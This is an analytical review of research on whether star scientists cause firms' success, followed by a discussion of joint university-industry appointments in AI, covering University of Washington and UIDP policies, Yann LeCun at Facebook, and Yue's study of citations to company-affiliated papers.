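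Zucker and colleagues also report that the location of leading scientists predicted where American firms entered the semiconductor industry, and that firms whose staff worked with such scientists had more and better patents. The patent result comes from a 1998 dissertation by Maximo Torero, who compared Silicon Valley with the Route 128 area around Boston. It suggests that the pattern is not limited to biotechnology. But Torero worked with Zucker and Darby and shared their approach, so his study is not a fully independent check.

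## Whether the ties caused the firms' success

Firms that wrote papers with star scientists had more patents than similar firms that did not, but the joint research may not have caused the patents. Stars may have chosen firms that were already promising, or their reputations may have helped the firms raise money. The firms' ordinary scientists may have done the important work, or their managers may have organized research in a way that both attracted stars and produced patents.

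### Stars may have chosen promising firms

Suppose two companies start in the same city and one has a better drug project. A professor will probably prefer to work with that company, which will probably win more patents even without the professor. Someone comparing the two companies would then credit the professor for extra patents that came from the better project. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joined each one rather than by joining itself.

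Zucker and colleagues removed part of this effect by holding constant, in their patent model, whether a firm was a new company, how long it had worked in biotechnology, whether it used recombinant DNA and how much venture capital it had received. A preference among stars for experienced or well-funded firms therefore does not fully explain the result. But the model cannot hold constant factors the researchers did not measure, such as the quality of a firm's managers or its main project.

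Zucker and colleagues had yearly data on the firms from 1976 to 1991, so they could have compared each firm with itself before and after it worked with a star. A regression does this by giving each firm its own constant, called a firm fixed effect, which removes the influence of any trait of the firm that stays the same. Their model has no firm fixed effects, so their estimate still depends on differences between firms. It also compares running totals of patents and papers up to the same year. If a firm won most of its patents in 1983 and first worked with a star in 1986, it would have high totals for both by 1990, and this would raise the star's estimated effect even though most of the patents came first.

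The researchers similarly warn that the link between venture capital and patents may partly reflect investors' skill at choosing promising firms rather than the effect of their money. The same could be true of professors. They understood the science better than most investors, and they often held shares, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

Selection is a more serious worry for stars who joined later than for founders, who cannot pick a company that is already doing well. Founders still choose which discovery to build a company on, and a good discovery might have led to patents without them. But if few other people could use the discovery, the company could hardly have succeeded without its founder or someone with the same know-how.

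The most cited stars also joined firms soonest, so the stars who worked with firms were not a random sample. Even if their work did produce patents, an average star might have produced fewer.

### What changed when drug companies hired stars

Lacetera, Cockburn and Henderson (2004), in *Do Firms Change Capabilities by Hiring New People?*, dealt with selection more directly. They point out that a company with a new research strategy may hire stars and reorganize its laboratories at the same time, so that the hiring coincides with the reorganization without causing it. They studied 21 large drug companies between 1980 and 1994, when the industry was moving from screening compounds at random to designing drugs from knowledge of how diseases work. They defined stars as scientists who had averaged more than five papers a year over some three-year period, and identified 936. The average company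 hired 3.7 stars a year. When they could trace a star's previous job, it was at a university, hospital or other nonbusiness organization 91% of the time.

To see whether stars changed the people around them, the researchers measured the share of other people named on a company's patent applications who also published papers within two years. This share averaged 64%. When a company hired about four more stars in a year, the share was about four percentage points higher the next year.

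Adding firm fixed effects barely changed the estimate, so permanent differences between companies do not seem to explain it. The researchers then used each company's earlier profits to predict how many stars it would hire. This method avoids selection if profits affect publishing only by paying for stars, but that assumption is doubtful because a profitable company can also give all its scientists more time for basic research. The estimated effect roughly doubled, though in one of the two versions it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers also modeled the decision to hire separately and found signs of selection, although hiring still appeared to have an effect.

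Lacetera and colleagues say they cannot settle the question of cause, and their company-level results rest on only 162 observations from 17 companies. Their study is still better designed to deal with selection than the biotechnology patent study, but it measures a change in how scientists work rather than drug counts or profits.

The effect of a new star also seemed to depend on the company. When the researchers let the effect vary between firms, they estimated no benefit where half of the inventors already published, and a growing benefit above that level. The exact level is unreliable because the measures overlap heavily, but a star may well achieve little among colleagues who do not follow the science. In firms with 10% more stars, each star also wrote about 6% more papers. Lacetera and colleagues cite a similar finding by Boris Groysberg that star financial analysts did worse for a time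 after changing employers, especially if they moved to a lower-ranked firm.

Another question is how a firm can profit from a star scientist whom its rivals could also hire. If companies bid against each other for a star, the star's pay may rise until it equals all the extra value the star creates. The firm profits only if the star is worth more there than elsewhere, for example because its staff and methods suit the star's work. Patent and product counts cannot show how the firm and the star divided the gain.

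### The firm's other scientists and its alliances

In *Building Dynamic Capabilities*, Rothaermel and Hess (2007) tested whether stars still mattered after accounting for the firm's other scientists. They tracked drug companies worldwide from 1980 to 2001 and identified about 135,000 scientists who had published while working for them. They classed 851 as stars, each with more than 27 papers and at least 847 citations. The average company employed about 17 stars and 197 other publishing scientists in a given year.

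When the researchers did not account for a company's other scientists, a company with 43 more stars had about 8% more biotechnology patents. When they did, the difference fell to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant. A company with 262 more non-star scientists had about 10% more patents. The two increases in staff differ in size because each is one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies varied. The researchers concluded that stars had no separate effect on patents and affected them only through their colleagues.

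The evidence for that conclusion is fairly thin. Given the margin of error, the true figure for 43 more stars could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 12%. The estimates also imply that one more star was associated with about three times the increase in patents associated with one more ordinary scientist. If stars attract or train other scientists, holding the number of those scientists constant removes part of the stars' contribution.

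Scientists interviewed for Hess and Rothaermel's *Intellectual Human Capital and the Emergence of Biotechnology* said that research in companies usually begins with published findings, which the company then develops into patents. Hess and Rothaermel argue that stars do more of the early work and other scientists more of the later work. If so, a patent count undervalues stars, but a firm also needs other scientists to develop the findings.

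Alliances do not seem to explain the firms' success on their own. Rothaermel and Hess counted alliances with universities, research institutes and biotechnology firms, and found no clear direct link between these and patents. Companies that bought biotechnology firms had slightly more patents. Alliances seemed to help more where a company spent heavily on its own research, and less where it already employed many non-star scientists.

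Grigoriou and Rothaermel (2014), in *Structural Microfoundations of Innovation*, used the patents of 106 drug companies from 1974 to 1998 to identify productive inventors who also had unusually wide networks of collaborators inside the firm or linked groups that were otherwise separate. Companies with such inventors had more and better patents, partly because the people around them became more effective. A professor who visits a firm once a week would find it hard to build such a network.

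All of these studies concern employees of drug companies, and most of those companies are large and established. The studies show that a star's value depends on colleagues, but they do not directly test what a small biotechnology firm gained from a professor who stayed at a university.

### Famous names and investors

A star could help a firm without doing any research for it. Stephan and Everhart (1998), in *The Changing Rewards to Science*, studied what university scientists earned from 52 biotechnology firms that went public from March 1990 on. They suggested that scientists were valuable to firms partly as a signal, because investors who cannot judge the science may take a respected professor's involvement as a sign that it is good.

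Zucker and colleagues reply that nearly all the scientists in top management had been there since the founding. That does not rule out signaling, because a famous founder can impress the first investors and employees long before a firm sells shares to the public. The prospectuses of the ten most valuable biotechnology companies of 1994 are better evidence against signaling, since a firm that valued stars mainly for their names would have advertised them. Seven of the companies had written papers with outside stars, but only four named a star in the prospectus. Genentech had more stars than any other firm and seems to have left them out unless they held a formal post in the company.

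Later research suggests that investors respond to prestige. Higgins, Stephan and Thursby (2011), in *Conveying quality and value in emerging industries*, argue that a Nobel laureate's connection with a firm signals the firm's quality when it goes public. They expected the signal to matter less as investors gained other ways to judge a firm. Rothaermel and Hess cite earlier work by Stephan and others, who found that laureates' reputations added considerably more to a firm's share price than the firm paid them.

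Signaling is a good explanation for the money firms raised but a poor one for their patents, since a patent examiner has no reason to favor a company with a famous adviser. Signaling could still have increased patents indirectly if the adviser's name brought in money that paid for research. Zucker and colleagues' patent model controls for venture capital but not for money raised by selling shares to the public, so it does not fully rule out this indirect effect.

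### Stars or good professors in general

Even if research with professors helped the firms, the professors may not have needed to be stars. The yearly patent data suggest that stars added something beyond what other leading professors brought, but the data with one observation per firm are much less clear.

The coefficient on star papers changes sign for some outcomes once the model also counts papers with professors at the 112 leading universities. It goes from 0.1006 to −0.0352 for human therapies and vaccines in development, and from 0.1201 to −0.0148 for the number of employees. For products on the market, the star coefficient stays positive and the one on university papers turns negative. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a firm developing drugs would have done better to avoid stars and work with other professors, while a firm with products to sell should have done the opposite.

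The researchers attribute the negative star coefficients to the overlap between the two counts. But overlap usually makes estimates imprecise, and the negative coefficient for therapies is almost five times its standard error. A few extreme companies may be part of the reason. One had 337 papers with university professors by 1990. These papers alone would multiply its predicted number of therapies in development by about 8,600, when no company had more than 22. Only negative coefficients elsewhere in the model can bring that prediction back down. If the same company also had the most papers by stars, which seems likely, this would make the star coefficients negative regardless of how stars affected other firms.

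The yearly patent data are less erratic, but they cover the same 342 firms. Separating the effect of stars from that of other professors would require more firms that worked with many of one and few of the other.

### What happened when stars died

The best evidence that stars make other people more productive comes from stars who died suddenly, because nobody chose which scientists would lose a star colleague. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honors. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003 at age 67 or younger while still active in research. The study excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have foreseen, leaving 112.

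These stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. The researchers matched almost every one to a scientist who had a similar career, publication record and history of working with a star, but whose star had not died. They compared each coauthor's output before and after the death, using the matched scientists to account for changes that would have happened anyway. A star's sudden death should be unrelated to a coauthor's own prospects, so selection is much less of a problem here than in the studies of firms.

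After a star died, coauthors' output fell by about 8%, with papers in highly cited journals given more weight. The drop was smaller but still clear among papers written without the star. The drop became apparent after three or four years, and output did not recover.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, because output fell most among those who worked on the topics closest to the star's. The fall was no larger when the star had recently served on a panel that awarded grants, which suggests that losing the star's influence over funding did not cause it. Close and recent collaborators did not suffer significantly more than others, so interrupted projects cannot explain the whole fall.

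This supports the view that stars matter to other scientists, but it fits less well with the idea that they pass on know-how mainly by working alongside them in the lab. On average, coauthors had last published with the star about nine years before the star died, and being in the same place seemed to matter less than working on similar questions.

The study does not show how much a firm gains from a star. It covers medical school professors and measures their papers and grants, not patents or products. A firm that loses a professor can hire someone else or drop the project, and it may already have learned the technique it needed. Gaining a star may also have a larger or smaller effect than losing one.

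A star may also hold some people back. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a follow-up study in which collaborators published much less in a star's field after the star died, while scientists who had not worked with the star published 8% more there. The newcomers' papers were especially likely to be highly cited. If stars discourage outsiders, comparing people with and without ties to a star will overstate what the star adds to the field as a whole.

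More recently, researchers have studied when ties to stars help firms rather than whether they do. *Reaching for the stars* (Colen, Belderbos and colleagues, 2022) examines when basic research with academic stars improves a firm's inventions. Economists have also followed individual AI researchers before and after they joined companies. This controls for fixed differences between people, but it measures the researchers' output rather than the firm's success.

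### How strong the evidence is

Selection is the most serious rival explanation because it could account for any of the firms' results. It probably does not explain all of them. Some stars founded their firms, the drug company results held up when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, and the sudden deaths show that stars can affect the people they have worked with. Stars also seem to depend on good colleagues and a suitable organization, so their effect probably varies from firm to firm.

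| Claim | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that wrote papers with stars had more patents than similar firms that did not | Strong | The pattern appears in both the California and the national data |
| Losing a star lowers the output of academic coauthors | Strong | The deaths were sudden, and the researchers had a matched comparison group |
| Working with leading professors caused part of the firms' success | Moderate | There is a plausible mechanism, but no study of the biotechnology firms rules out selection |
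| A star's value depends on the firm's other staff and its organization | Moderate | Several studies of drug companies point this way, but they cover employees rather than visiting professors |
| A famous scientist helps a firm raise money | Moderate | Investors seem to respond to prestige, though prestige often goes with good science |
| Stars helped firms more than other good professors did | Weak | The two measures overlap, and the results change from one outcome to another |
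| Five papers with a star raise a firm's patents by 55% | Weak | The figure includes selection and the firm's work with other professors |

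## How a joint university and company appointment works

The clearest biotechnology results concerned professors based outside the firm, while the drug company studies followed scientists the companies employed. A professor with a joint appointment belongs to both groups. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 artificial intelligence researchers who worked with a university team and a company team at the same time.

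Universities and companies seldom publish their contracts for joint appointments, but sample documents, university policies and accounts from people who hold these posts give a fair idea of the terms. A checklist from the University Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP, 2020), an association of universities and companies, lists 18 items for the two employers to settle, including travel and tenure.

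### Division of time

Professors can usually do some paid work for a company without a joint appointment, commonly up to about a day a week. The University of Washington's *Outside Professional Work for Compensation (Form 1460)* sets the limit at one day in every seven, or 52 days a year for a full-time professor and 39 for one with a nine-month appointment. Eight hours, including travel, count as a day. The professor needs approval before starting and again every year. The university reviews more closely what it calls "deeper involvement", such as a management job or a key continuing role in the company's research.

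A professor who wants more time than this generally has to take full or partial leave. University of Washington guidelines limit unpaid leave to two years in a row unless the university grants an exception. A sabbatical is another option, but it normally lasts only one or two semesters, and most companies that answered a UIDP survey had no sabbatical program for professors.

A joint appointment divides a professor's time between a university and a company for years. It can begin with a joint recruitment, a professor's own request, or a company's purchase of a start-up. The split varies widely. The University of Washington's computer science school lets professors spend up to a third of their time at a company indefinitely, while Yann LeCun spent 80% of his at Facebook and remained a professor at New York University (NYU), which left him about one day a week for the university. A consultant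 typically spends one day a week on work for the company.

Neither employer can easily check how a professor splits their time, because the professor may be thinking about the same problem in both places. UIDP's checklist includes effort reporting, the records a university keeps of how its staff divide their working time. It also includes performance reviews, which matter because a professor could satisfy one employer by neglecting the other.

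### Salary and benefits

Each employer normally pays for its own share of the professor's time. The University of Washington's *Faculty Unpaid Leave of Absence Request Form* (2025) requires professors on partial leave to accept a proportional cut in pay and duties.

A professor who moves to a company half-time can earn much more than a full-time university salary. In *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018), Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that researchers who could build autonomous systems earned three to five times as much at a technology company. At those rates, a professor who split the week equally would earn two to three times the old salary while keeping a university post. The company may pay partly in shares, which give the professor a financial interest in its success even while working for the university.

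Benefits need a separate agreement, because a part-time post may not qualify for health insurance or a full pension. The department also has to cover the teaching the professor gives up. When two professors each go on half leave, the department frees up one salary, but it may hesitate to spend it on a permanent replacement if either might return full time.

Some companies pay the university as well. In 2014 DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought that year, recruited seven academics from Oxford, three of whom remained professors there. Matthews reports that Google gave their departments a "significant seven-figure sum".

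### Inventions and code

A university usually keeps a claim on what its professors invent, even when they consult. The University of Florida's *University IP Policy Rider for Faculty Consulting Agreements* (2026), a page that professors attach to their contracts with companies, states that the professor must still follow the university's intellectual property rules. The University of Iowa requires its own paragraph in any consulting agreement that assigns inventions to a company. If a professor leaves it out, the university will tell the company that the professor had no authority to sign. Iowa makes exceptions, such as when the professor only advises on technology the company already owns.

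These rules would not suit a company that employs a professor for half the week and expects to own the work. Under UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021), each employer gives up any claim to what the professor creates for the other. The professor, the company and the university all sign it. The waiver covers source code and algorithms as well as patents, which is important in AI because much of the valuable work is software. An attachment describes the professor's post and research focus at the university, which provides some record of which subjects belonged to the university.

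The letter divides ownership by where the professor was working, whose resources the professor used and which employer received the work. Suppose a professor designs a training method with a student on campus and then tests it on the company's computers. The method would come partly from each job, but everyone agrees in the letter that the two jobs are independent. A professor who does the same kind of research in both jobs will find it hard to keep them independent.

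Facebook's public stance on intellectual property was relaxed. LeCun told GeekWire in 2018 that the company was "not too possessive about IP" and never used its patents to stop others from using its technology. That stance makes mixed projects easier, but a professor would be safer with the promise written into the contract.

### Publication, computers and data

UIDP's sample letter has no clause on publishing, so the employers have to settle that elsewhere. A company will usually want to check a paper for trade secrets and may want time to apply for a patent before it is published. Yue lists publication oversight committees among the ways firms constrain their researchers. The professor needs to know who reviews a paper, how long the review can take, and whether the company can refuse permission or only ask for a delay.

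Professors with these posts have mostly described few restrictions. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who joined Facebook in 2018, told Axios (*A feud atop AI's commanding heights*) that researchers there chose their own subjects and could publish results that made the company look bad. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was then Uber's chief scientist, told Matthews that openness was the norm in the field, although Uber was careful with commercially sensitive information. DeepMind's spokeswoman said the company did not influence whom its dual-affiliated researchers worked with elsewhere, but she did not answer when Matthews asked whether it restricted what they could publish. These accounts all date from 2018, and a company can change its publication policy while a professor works there.

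Computers and data are a large part of what the company offers. LeCun told Fortune (2018) that professors also wanted engineering support they could not get at a university. But the company may not let the professor use its data for university research or let students see it. If a paper depends on private data, other scientists cannot repeat the work, and the professor may not be able to continue it after leaving the company.

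The university also restricts the use of its resources. UIDP's *Request for Approval of Outside Professional Work for Compensation* (2020), a sample form for consultants modeled on Washington's, permits only limited use of university equipment for outside work. Anyone planning original research for a company also explains on the form why the company is not sponsoring that research at the university instead. The university would usually own the results of the sponsored research.

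### Students

Students have a lot at stake in a professor's joint appointment, but they are not parties to it. UIDP's sample waiver covers only what the professor creates, so a student who contributes code to a company project needs a separate agreement. A professor also influences a student's thesis topic, funding and job references, so the student may find it hard to refuse a project that suits the professor's other employer, or to complain that the professor is rarely on campus.

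The Allen School, the University of Washington's school of computer science, requires a second adviser for students who work with a professor as part of the professor's company job. The second adviser has no stake in the company, so the student has someone else to turn to. In a program with Berkeley, Facebook planned up to eight joint projects a year for five years, each with a student, the student's faculty adviser and a company researcher, under open-science terms. This gives the roles of adviser and company researcher to different people, whereas a professor with a joint appointment may hold both.

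Students can gain from the arrangement too. Facebook offered them computing power, scholarships and colleagues with a wider range of expertise. These help most when the student's project suits the company, and do little for a student who mainly needs more of the adviser's time.

### How an appointment ends

Either employer may end its part of the appointment, or the professor may resign from one job and keep the other. A tenured professor's university job is more secure than the company job, because a company can close a laboratory when its plans change. A professor on leave from the university can return to full duties there, but one who has formally resigned half of the post would have to persuade the university to restore it.

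If the company job ends suddenly, the professor may lose access to code and data in the middle of a project. A student who depends on that code and data could lose a year's work. A careful contract would cover unfinished papers and give students time to finish.

### Facebook and Yann LeCun

LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013, according to the company's *Yann LeCun*. Facebook had first asked him for advice and the names of potential hires. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he recalled telling Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he would not leave NYU or New York. Facebook agreed and put him in charge of a new AI laboratory with an office up the street from the university.

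He kept his university laboratory, students and teaching, but stepped down as director of the data science center. He also expected his NYU group to work more on principles and less on applications. That would have made his two jobs easier to tell apart, but it also meant his company job was already shaping what his university laboratory studied.

By July 2018, Facebook AI Research (FAIR) had about 170 people. LeCun's announcement that month listed 13 researchers, including himself, who held posts at both FAIR and a university. They came from ten universities in North America, Britain and Israel. Jessica Hodgins, for example, was to lead a new FAIR laboratory in Pittsburgh while working part-time at Carnegie Mellon. Facebook promised millions of dollars to the schools it had hired from, so that professors would spend less time raising money.

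LeCun said that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, to avoid disrupting their departments. Carnegie Mellon had three, including Yaser Sheikh, who had split his time between the campus and Facebook since 2015, according to the university. Sheikh ran a different Facebook laboratory, so LeCun may have been counting only FAIR, though a department loses the same amount of teaching whichever laboratory hires its professor.

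The model depended on the company wanting a laboratory for long-term, open research, and by 2025 the company's priorities had shifted. Smith (2025) reports that Meta cut about 600 positions from its AI division that October, and attributes LeCun's plan to leave partly to a disagreement over the role of research in a business driven by product deadlines. According to People Matters' *Meta loses AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun*, he announced his departure in November, after 12 years, and said he would keep a partnership with Meta. He has since criticized Meta for disbanding FAIR's robotics team. Robotics had been a main subject of the Pittsburgh laboratory.

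Business Insider's *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager* reports that LeCun became executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris start-up, and planned to continue teaching at NYU. His university post outlasted his job at Meta, which had taken up four-fifths of his time. This suggests that dual affiliation can keep a professor connected to a university for many years, though LeCun had unusual freedom to set his own terms.

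### The Allen School at the University of Washington

The Allen School has a formal exception to the University of Washington's leave policy. UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) describes the exception as having an eight-year record, so it began around 2016. The normal rules apply for the first two years of leave. After that, a professor can apply for one of several longer arrangements, which the school reviews every year.

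| Arrangement at Washington | Time away from the university | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Up to one day a week | Needs new approval each year |
| Ordinary unpaid leave | Part or all of the post | Two years in a row without an exception |
| Allen School, smaller share | Up to 33% | No fixed limit, with annual renewal |
| Allen School, larger share | Up to 50% | Four years, with annual renewal |

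After four years on 50% leave, the professor must either cut the leave to 33% or resign half of the university post. A professor who resigns half can keep both jobs indefinitely. The four-year limit stops a department from holding half a post open forever for someone who may never return to it.

As of January 30, 2024, 19 of the school's 75 tenure-track professors were in joint employment with companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and Nvidia, though the number may have changed since. If all 19 had spent a third to a half of their time away, the school would have lost the equivalent of about six to ten full-time professors, or 8% to 13% of its tenure-track faculty.

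Ed Lazowska, a professor at the school, told UIDP that the school had no significant problems with these appointments. Questions about ownership came up less often than conflicts of commitment, in which outside work takes time or loyalty that a professor owes to the university. The annual reviews and second advisers address these conflicts. But Lazowska defends the policy, and UIDP, which counts Washington as a member, promotes such partnerships. Graduation times, teaching records and students' views would be better evidence of how well the safeguards work.

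### The dispute over serving two masters

In 2018 the computer scientists Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros criticized dual affiliation in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that it harms students and holds back research and innovation. The title comes from a Bible passage in which a servant of two masters ends up devoted to one and despising the other. It implies that careful scheduling would not solve the problem, because the professor's loyalty would still be divided.

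The harm to students is clearest when a professor spends 80% of the week at a company, which leaves one day for the university. Moore told Matthews that professors typically work with five to ten graduate students. Meeting each of them for an hour would fill most or all of that day, before any teaching or committee work. A professor can work longer hours, which is hard to keep up, or see students at the company, which moves their training into its offices.

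The charge about research depends more on what the company wants. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, told Axios that industrial laboratories are "also accountable to the corporation". Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon gave the example of social media, where a university researcher might ask how it changes the way people think, while the company might ask whether sad posts keep people using its product longer. Malik replied that researchers at Facebook set their own agendas and spent less time chasing grants. Both views could be right, since a company can leave its researchers free and still hire mainly those whose interests match its own.

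LeCun had defended joint appointments to reporters in July 2018, mostly against the charge that Facebook was draining universities of talent. He pointed out that professors of law and medicine had long combined teaching with practice. He also said that Facebook needed universities to keep training students, some of whom it would later hire. In remarks reported by Brackett, he contrasted Facebook with companies that hired large numbers of professors full time and bound them to secrecy.

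The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a teaching hospital exists partly to train doctors, so a professor can often teach there while treating patients. A company laboratory may take interns, but training students is not its main purpose. LeCun's point about future hires is stronger, but it applies to the industry as a whole, since a single company can hire a professor and still recruit graduates from elsewhere. Lazowska himself told Axios that hiring top faculty was a tragedy of the commons, in which each company's recruiting reduces the supply of new experts for all of them.

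Universities mainly defend the model as a way to keep people who would otherwise leave. Lazowska told UIDP that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero". In 2018 Moore was losing 10 to 15 of about 200 faculty members a year to industry, while about five a year came from industry. He welcomed Facebook's Pittsburgh laboratory partly because Hodgins and her colleague Abhinav Gupta would keep teaching at Carnegie Mellon.

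A joint appointment helps a university keep a professor's time if the professor would otherwise leave. Suppose a professor asks to spend 80% of the week at a company and would either resign or stay full time if the university refused. Agreeing keeps a fifth of the professor's time, while refusing keeps all of it or none, so refusing is better on average unless the chance of resignation is above 80%. The threshold is 50% for an even split and 33% for the smaller company share at the Allen School. This calculation counts only the professor's hours and ignores the salary the university saves and the company's money and equipment. Still, the retention argument is much stronger when the company takes a third of a professor's time than when it takes four-fifths.

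Etzioni similarly suggested that an even split would be better than 80-20. The critics Axios interviewed would rather have companies pay for endowed chairs, fellowships and grants, so that professors would not need a second employer to fund their research. A researcher interviewed in RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2020 Daily* (2020) thought dual affiliation was positive overall but had to evolve so that universities could keep functioning fairly. The researcher also noted that traditional funding for basic research had become harder to get.

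## How company affiliation changes a professor's research

A company post gives a professor computers, data and engineers, but it may also shift their research toward problems the company wants solved. Yue's October 2023 draft on AI researchers with both university and company ties is the main attempt to measure which effect is larger.

### Choosing a project and carrying it out

In Yue's model, a researcher has several ideas, each with a scientific value and a value to the firm. At a university, the researcher picks the idea with the highest scientific value, but at a firm the same researcher picks the one with the highest value to the firm, because of contract terms, pressure from product teams or the colleagues and tools available. The firm's resources then improve the work, multiplying the paper's scientific value by a factor *R*, which is 1 at a university.

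Suppose a professor has three ideas, with these invented scores:

| Project | Scientific value | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a rare disease | 10 | 2 |
| Running speech recognition on a phone | 8 | 9 |
| Choosing which advertisements to show | 3 | 6 |

The professor chooses the diagnosis project at the university and writes a paper worth 10. At the firm, the professor chooses speech recognition, and the paper is worth 12 if *R* is 1.5. Science gains because the firm's resources make up for the weaker idea, as they do whenever *R* is above 1.25 (10 divided by 8). But if the advertising project were worth 10 to the firm, the professor would choose that instead, and the paper would be worth only 4.5.

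If the diagnosis project were also the most valuable to the firm, the constraint would not lower the paper's value, which would be 15. For this reason, Yue expects the company advantage to be largest among the most cited papers. He also expects the advantage to grow with the firm's resources, and company papers to be closer to the firm's commercial interests.

Real firms are probably less strict than those in the model, as Malik's comments to Axios about Facebook suggest. But a company can still steer people who are formally free by building a team around one subject and giving it the best tools.

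### Hinton's work on distillation

Yue illustrates the model with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who took leave from the University of Toronto to work at Google. In 2015 Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean released a paper on distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model learns from the right answer to each example, as in ordinary training, and also from the probabilities that the large model assigns to the wrong answers. For a picture of a dog, the large model might give "wolf" a small probability and "truck" almost none. The small model can then perform nearly as well as the large one with much less memory and computing power.

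Model distillation was useful to Google, which wanted models that could run on phones. Researchers at Cornell had developed it nearly a decade earlier, but Hinton's team had Google's speech and image data and enough computing power to show that it worked for neural networks at scale. The project also continued Hinton's university research, so he gave up little of his own research to work on something useful to Google. A conference rejected the team's paper, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations.

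Hinton might have written an equally influential paper in Toronto, since 11 of his other papers have more citations. Yue's data also exclude the distillation paper because he left out preprints, which are papers that authors post online without formal publication.

### Comparing papers by the same person

Yue found his 3,965 researchers by searching leading AI conferences for authors who had listed both a university and a company affiliation on the same paper. He then collected the other journal and conference papers they had published in the same year. This produced 77,847 records from about 62,000 different papers, because a paper by two of these researchers counts twice.

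One of these researchers was Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor who also led research at Facebook. In 2018 she wrote with company colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and with university colleagues about a smart wheelchair and about treating cancer in mice. Yue compares papers like these by the same scientist, so a difference in citations cannot come from one scientist being better or more famous than another.

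One version of his regression is:

ln(1 + citations) = *β* × company share + a constant for that person in that year + other controls

The company share is 0 when all authors give only university addresses and 1 when all give only company addresses. The other controls include the university and the coauthors' experience. Yue counts a paper's citations over five years and divides them by the average for the field, so a score of 1 means the paper was cited as often as the field's average.

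Few people in the data had a long joint appointment like LeCun's. The median researcher listed both a university and a company address on one paper in one year, which could also happen during a sabbatical or a change of jobs. The results are therefore better evidence about working with a company team than about dividing a career between two employers.

### The citation advantage

At the leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations in five years, compared with 38 for papers without it. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) also found that AI papers with a company author drew more citations, and *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that papers by all-industry teams tended to get more attention. But an earlier study that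 Färber and Tampakis review found no significant difference at five conferences between 2004 and 2016. All of these studies compare different people, and companies tend to hire researchers whose work already draws many citations.

When Yue compared papers by the same person in the same year, the gap shrank from about 200% to between 12% and 44%, depending on the type of regression. The 12% estimate comes from the version above, which uses logarithms to reduce the influence of a few extremely popular papers. The 44% estimate comes from a Poisson regression, which gives those papers more weight and is the method Zucker and colleagues used for patents. Both estimates compare an all-company paper with an all-university one. For a paper with a company share of one half, the lower estimate implies a gain of only about 6%.

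All-company papers had the largest advantage at the highest levels, as the model predicts. The table shows how much more often they reached each level. Even an equal gain for every paper would increase the number above a high threshold by a larger proportion than the number above a low one, so the last column gives the increase Yue would expect in that case.

| Citation level | Increase found | Increase expected from an equal gain |
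|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 64% | 41% |
| Top 5% | 54% | 22% |
| Top 10% | 30% | 29% |
| Top 25% | 17% | 20% |
| Top 50% | 11% | 12% |

Only the top 5% and top 1% show a much larger increase than an equal gain would produce. The margin of error for the top 1% is also wide, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 5% to 120%.

Yue measured a company's resources by how much research it published that year. The estimated gain was about 14% at a company with average output and about 20 percentage points higher at one whose output was one standard deviation above average. The estimated effect for Google was about 30%, and more than 20 other companies, most of them large technology firms, also contributed to the overall gain. These results fit the idea that resources matter, but a company that publishes many papers is also better known, and its name may attract readers.

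### The shift of research topics

Company involvement was also associated with different subjects. An all-company paper was 6.8 percentage points more likely to be classified as computer science. It was 53% less likely to be classified as medicine, 74% less likely as biochemistry and 10% less likely as physics. These labels describe the journal or conference rather than the paper, but Yue found the same general pattern using labels for individual papers.

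Yue treats this shift as evidence that firms constrain their researchers. But his comparison shows how people divide subjects between their two teams, which need not mean that a company post changes their work as a whole. Pineau could keep her medical projects at McGill and do her computer science at Facebook. To find out whether she spent less time on medicine after joining Facebook, Yue would have to compare everything she published before and after. Broad subject labels can also hide smaller changes, such as a computer scientist moving from a theoretical question to a product problem.

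The topic shift does not explain the citation advantage, at least at this level of detail, because controlling for subject barely changed the estimated gain.

### Why the citation gain may not come from the company

Yue calls his estimate a conditional correlation because professors choose which projects to take to the company. Suppose a professor has one idea that would draw 30 citations anywhere and another that would draw 20. If the professor develops the first at the company, its paper gets 50% more citations than the other, even though the company added nothing.

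Yue replies that professors would have little reason to take their best ideas to a company unless its resources would improve them. This is only partly convincing, because a professor may save the best ideas for the employer that pays more, or for experienced colleagues who can finish quickly. At the university, the same professor may take on modest projects to train students. Yue partly addresses this by controlling for coauthors' experience, but he cannot measure how promising an idea was at the start. Even if company resources help, the selection of ideas could account for much of the 12% to 44%.

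He also looked at papers written with earlier collaborators, since those projects are more likely to come from an existing partnership than from a deliberate choice of institution. The gain was about 11% for papers with at least one earlier collaborator. For papers whose coauthors were all earlier collaborators, it was about 6% and no longer statistically significant, partly because there were fewer such papers.

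The gain also fell to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant when Yue compared papers in the same journal or conference, but the advantage in reaching the top 1% remained. This comparison may be too strict, because a company's resources could help a paper get into a better conference. The evidence for a large average gain is weaker than the evidence that company teams produce more of the most cited papers.

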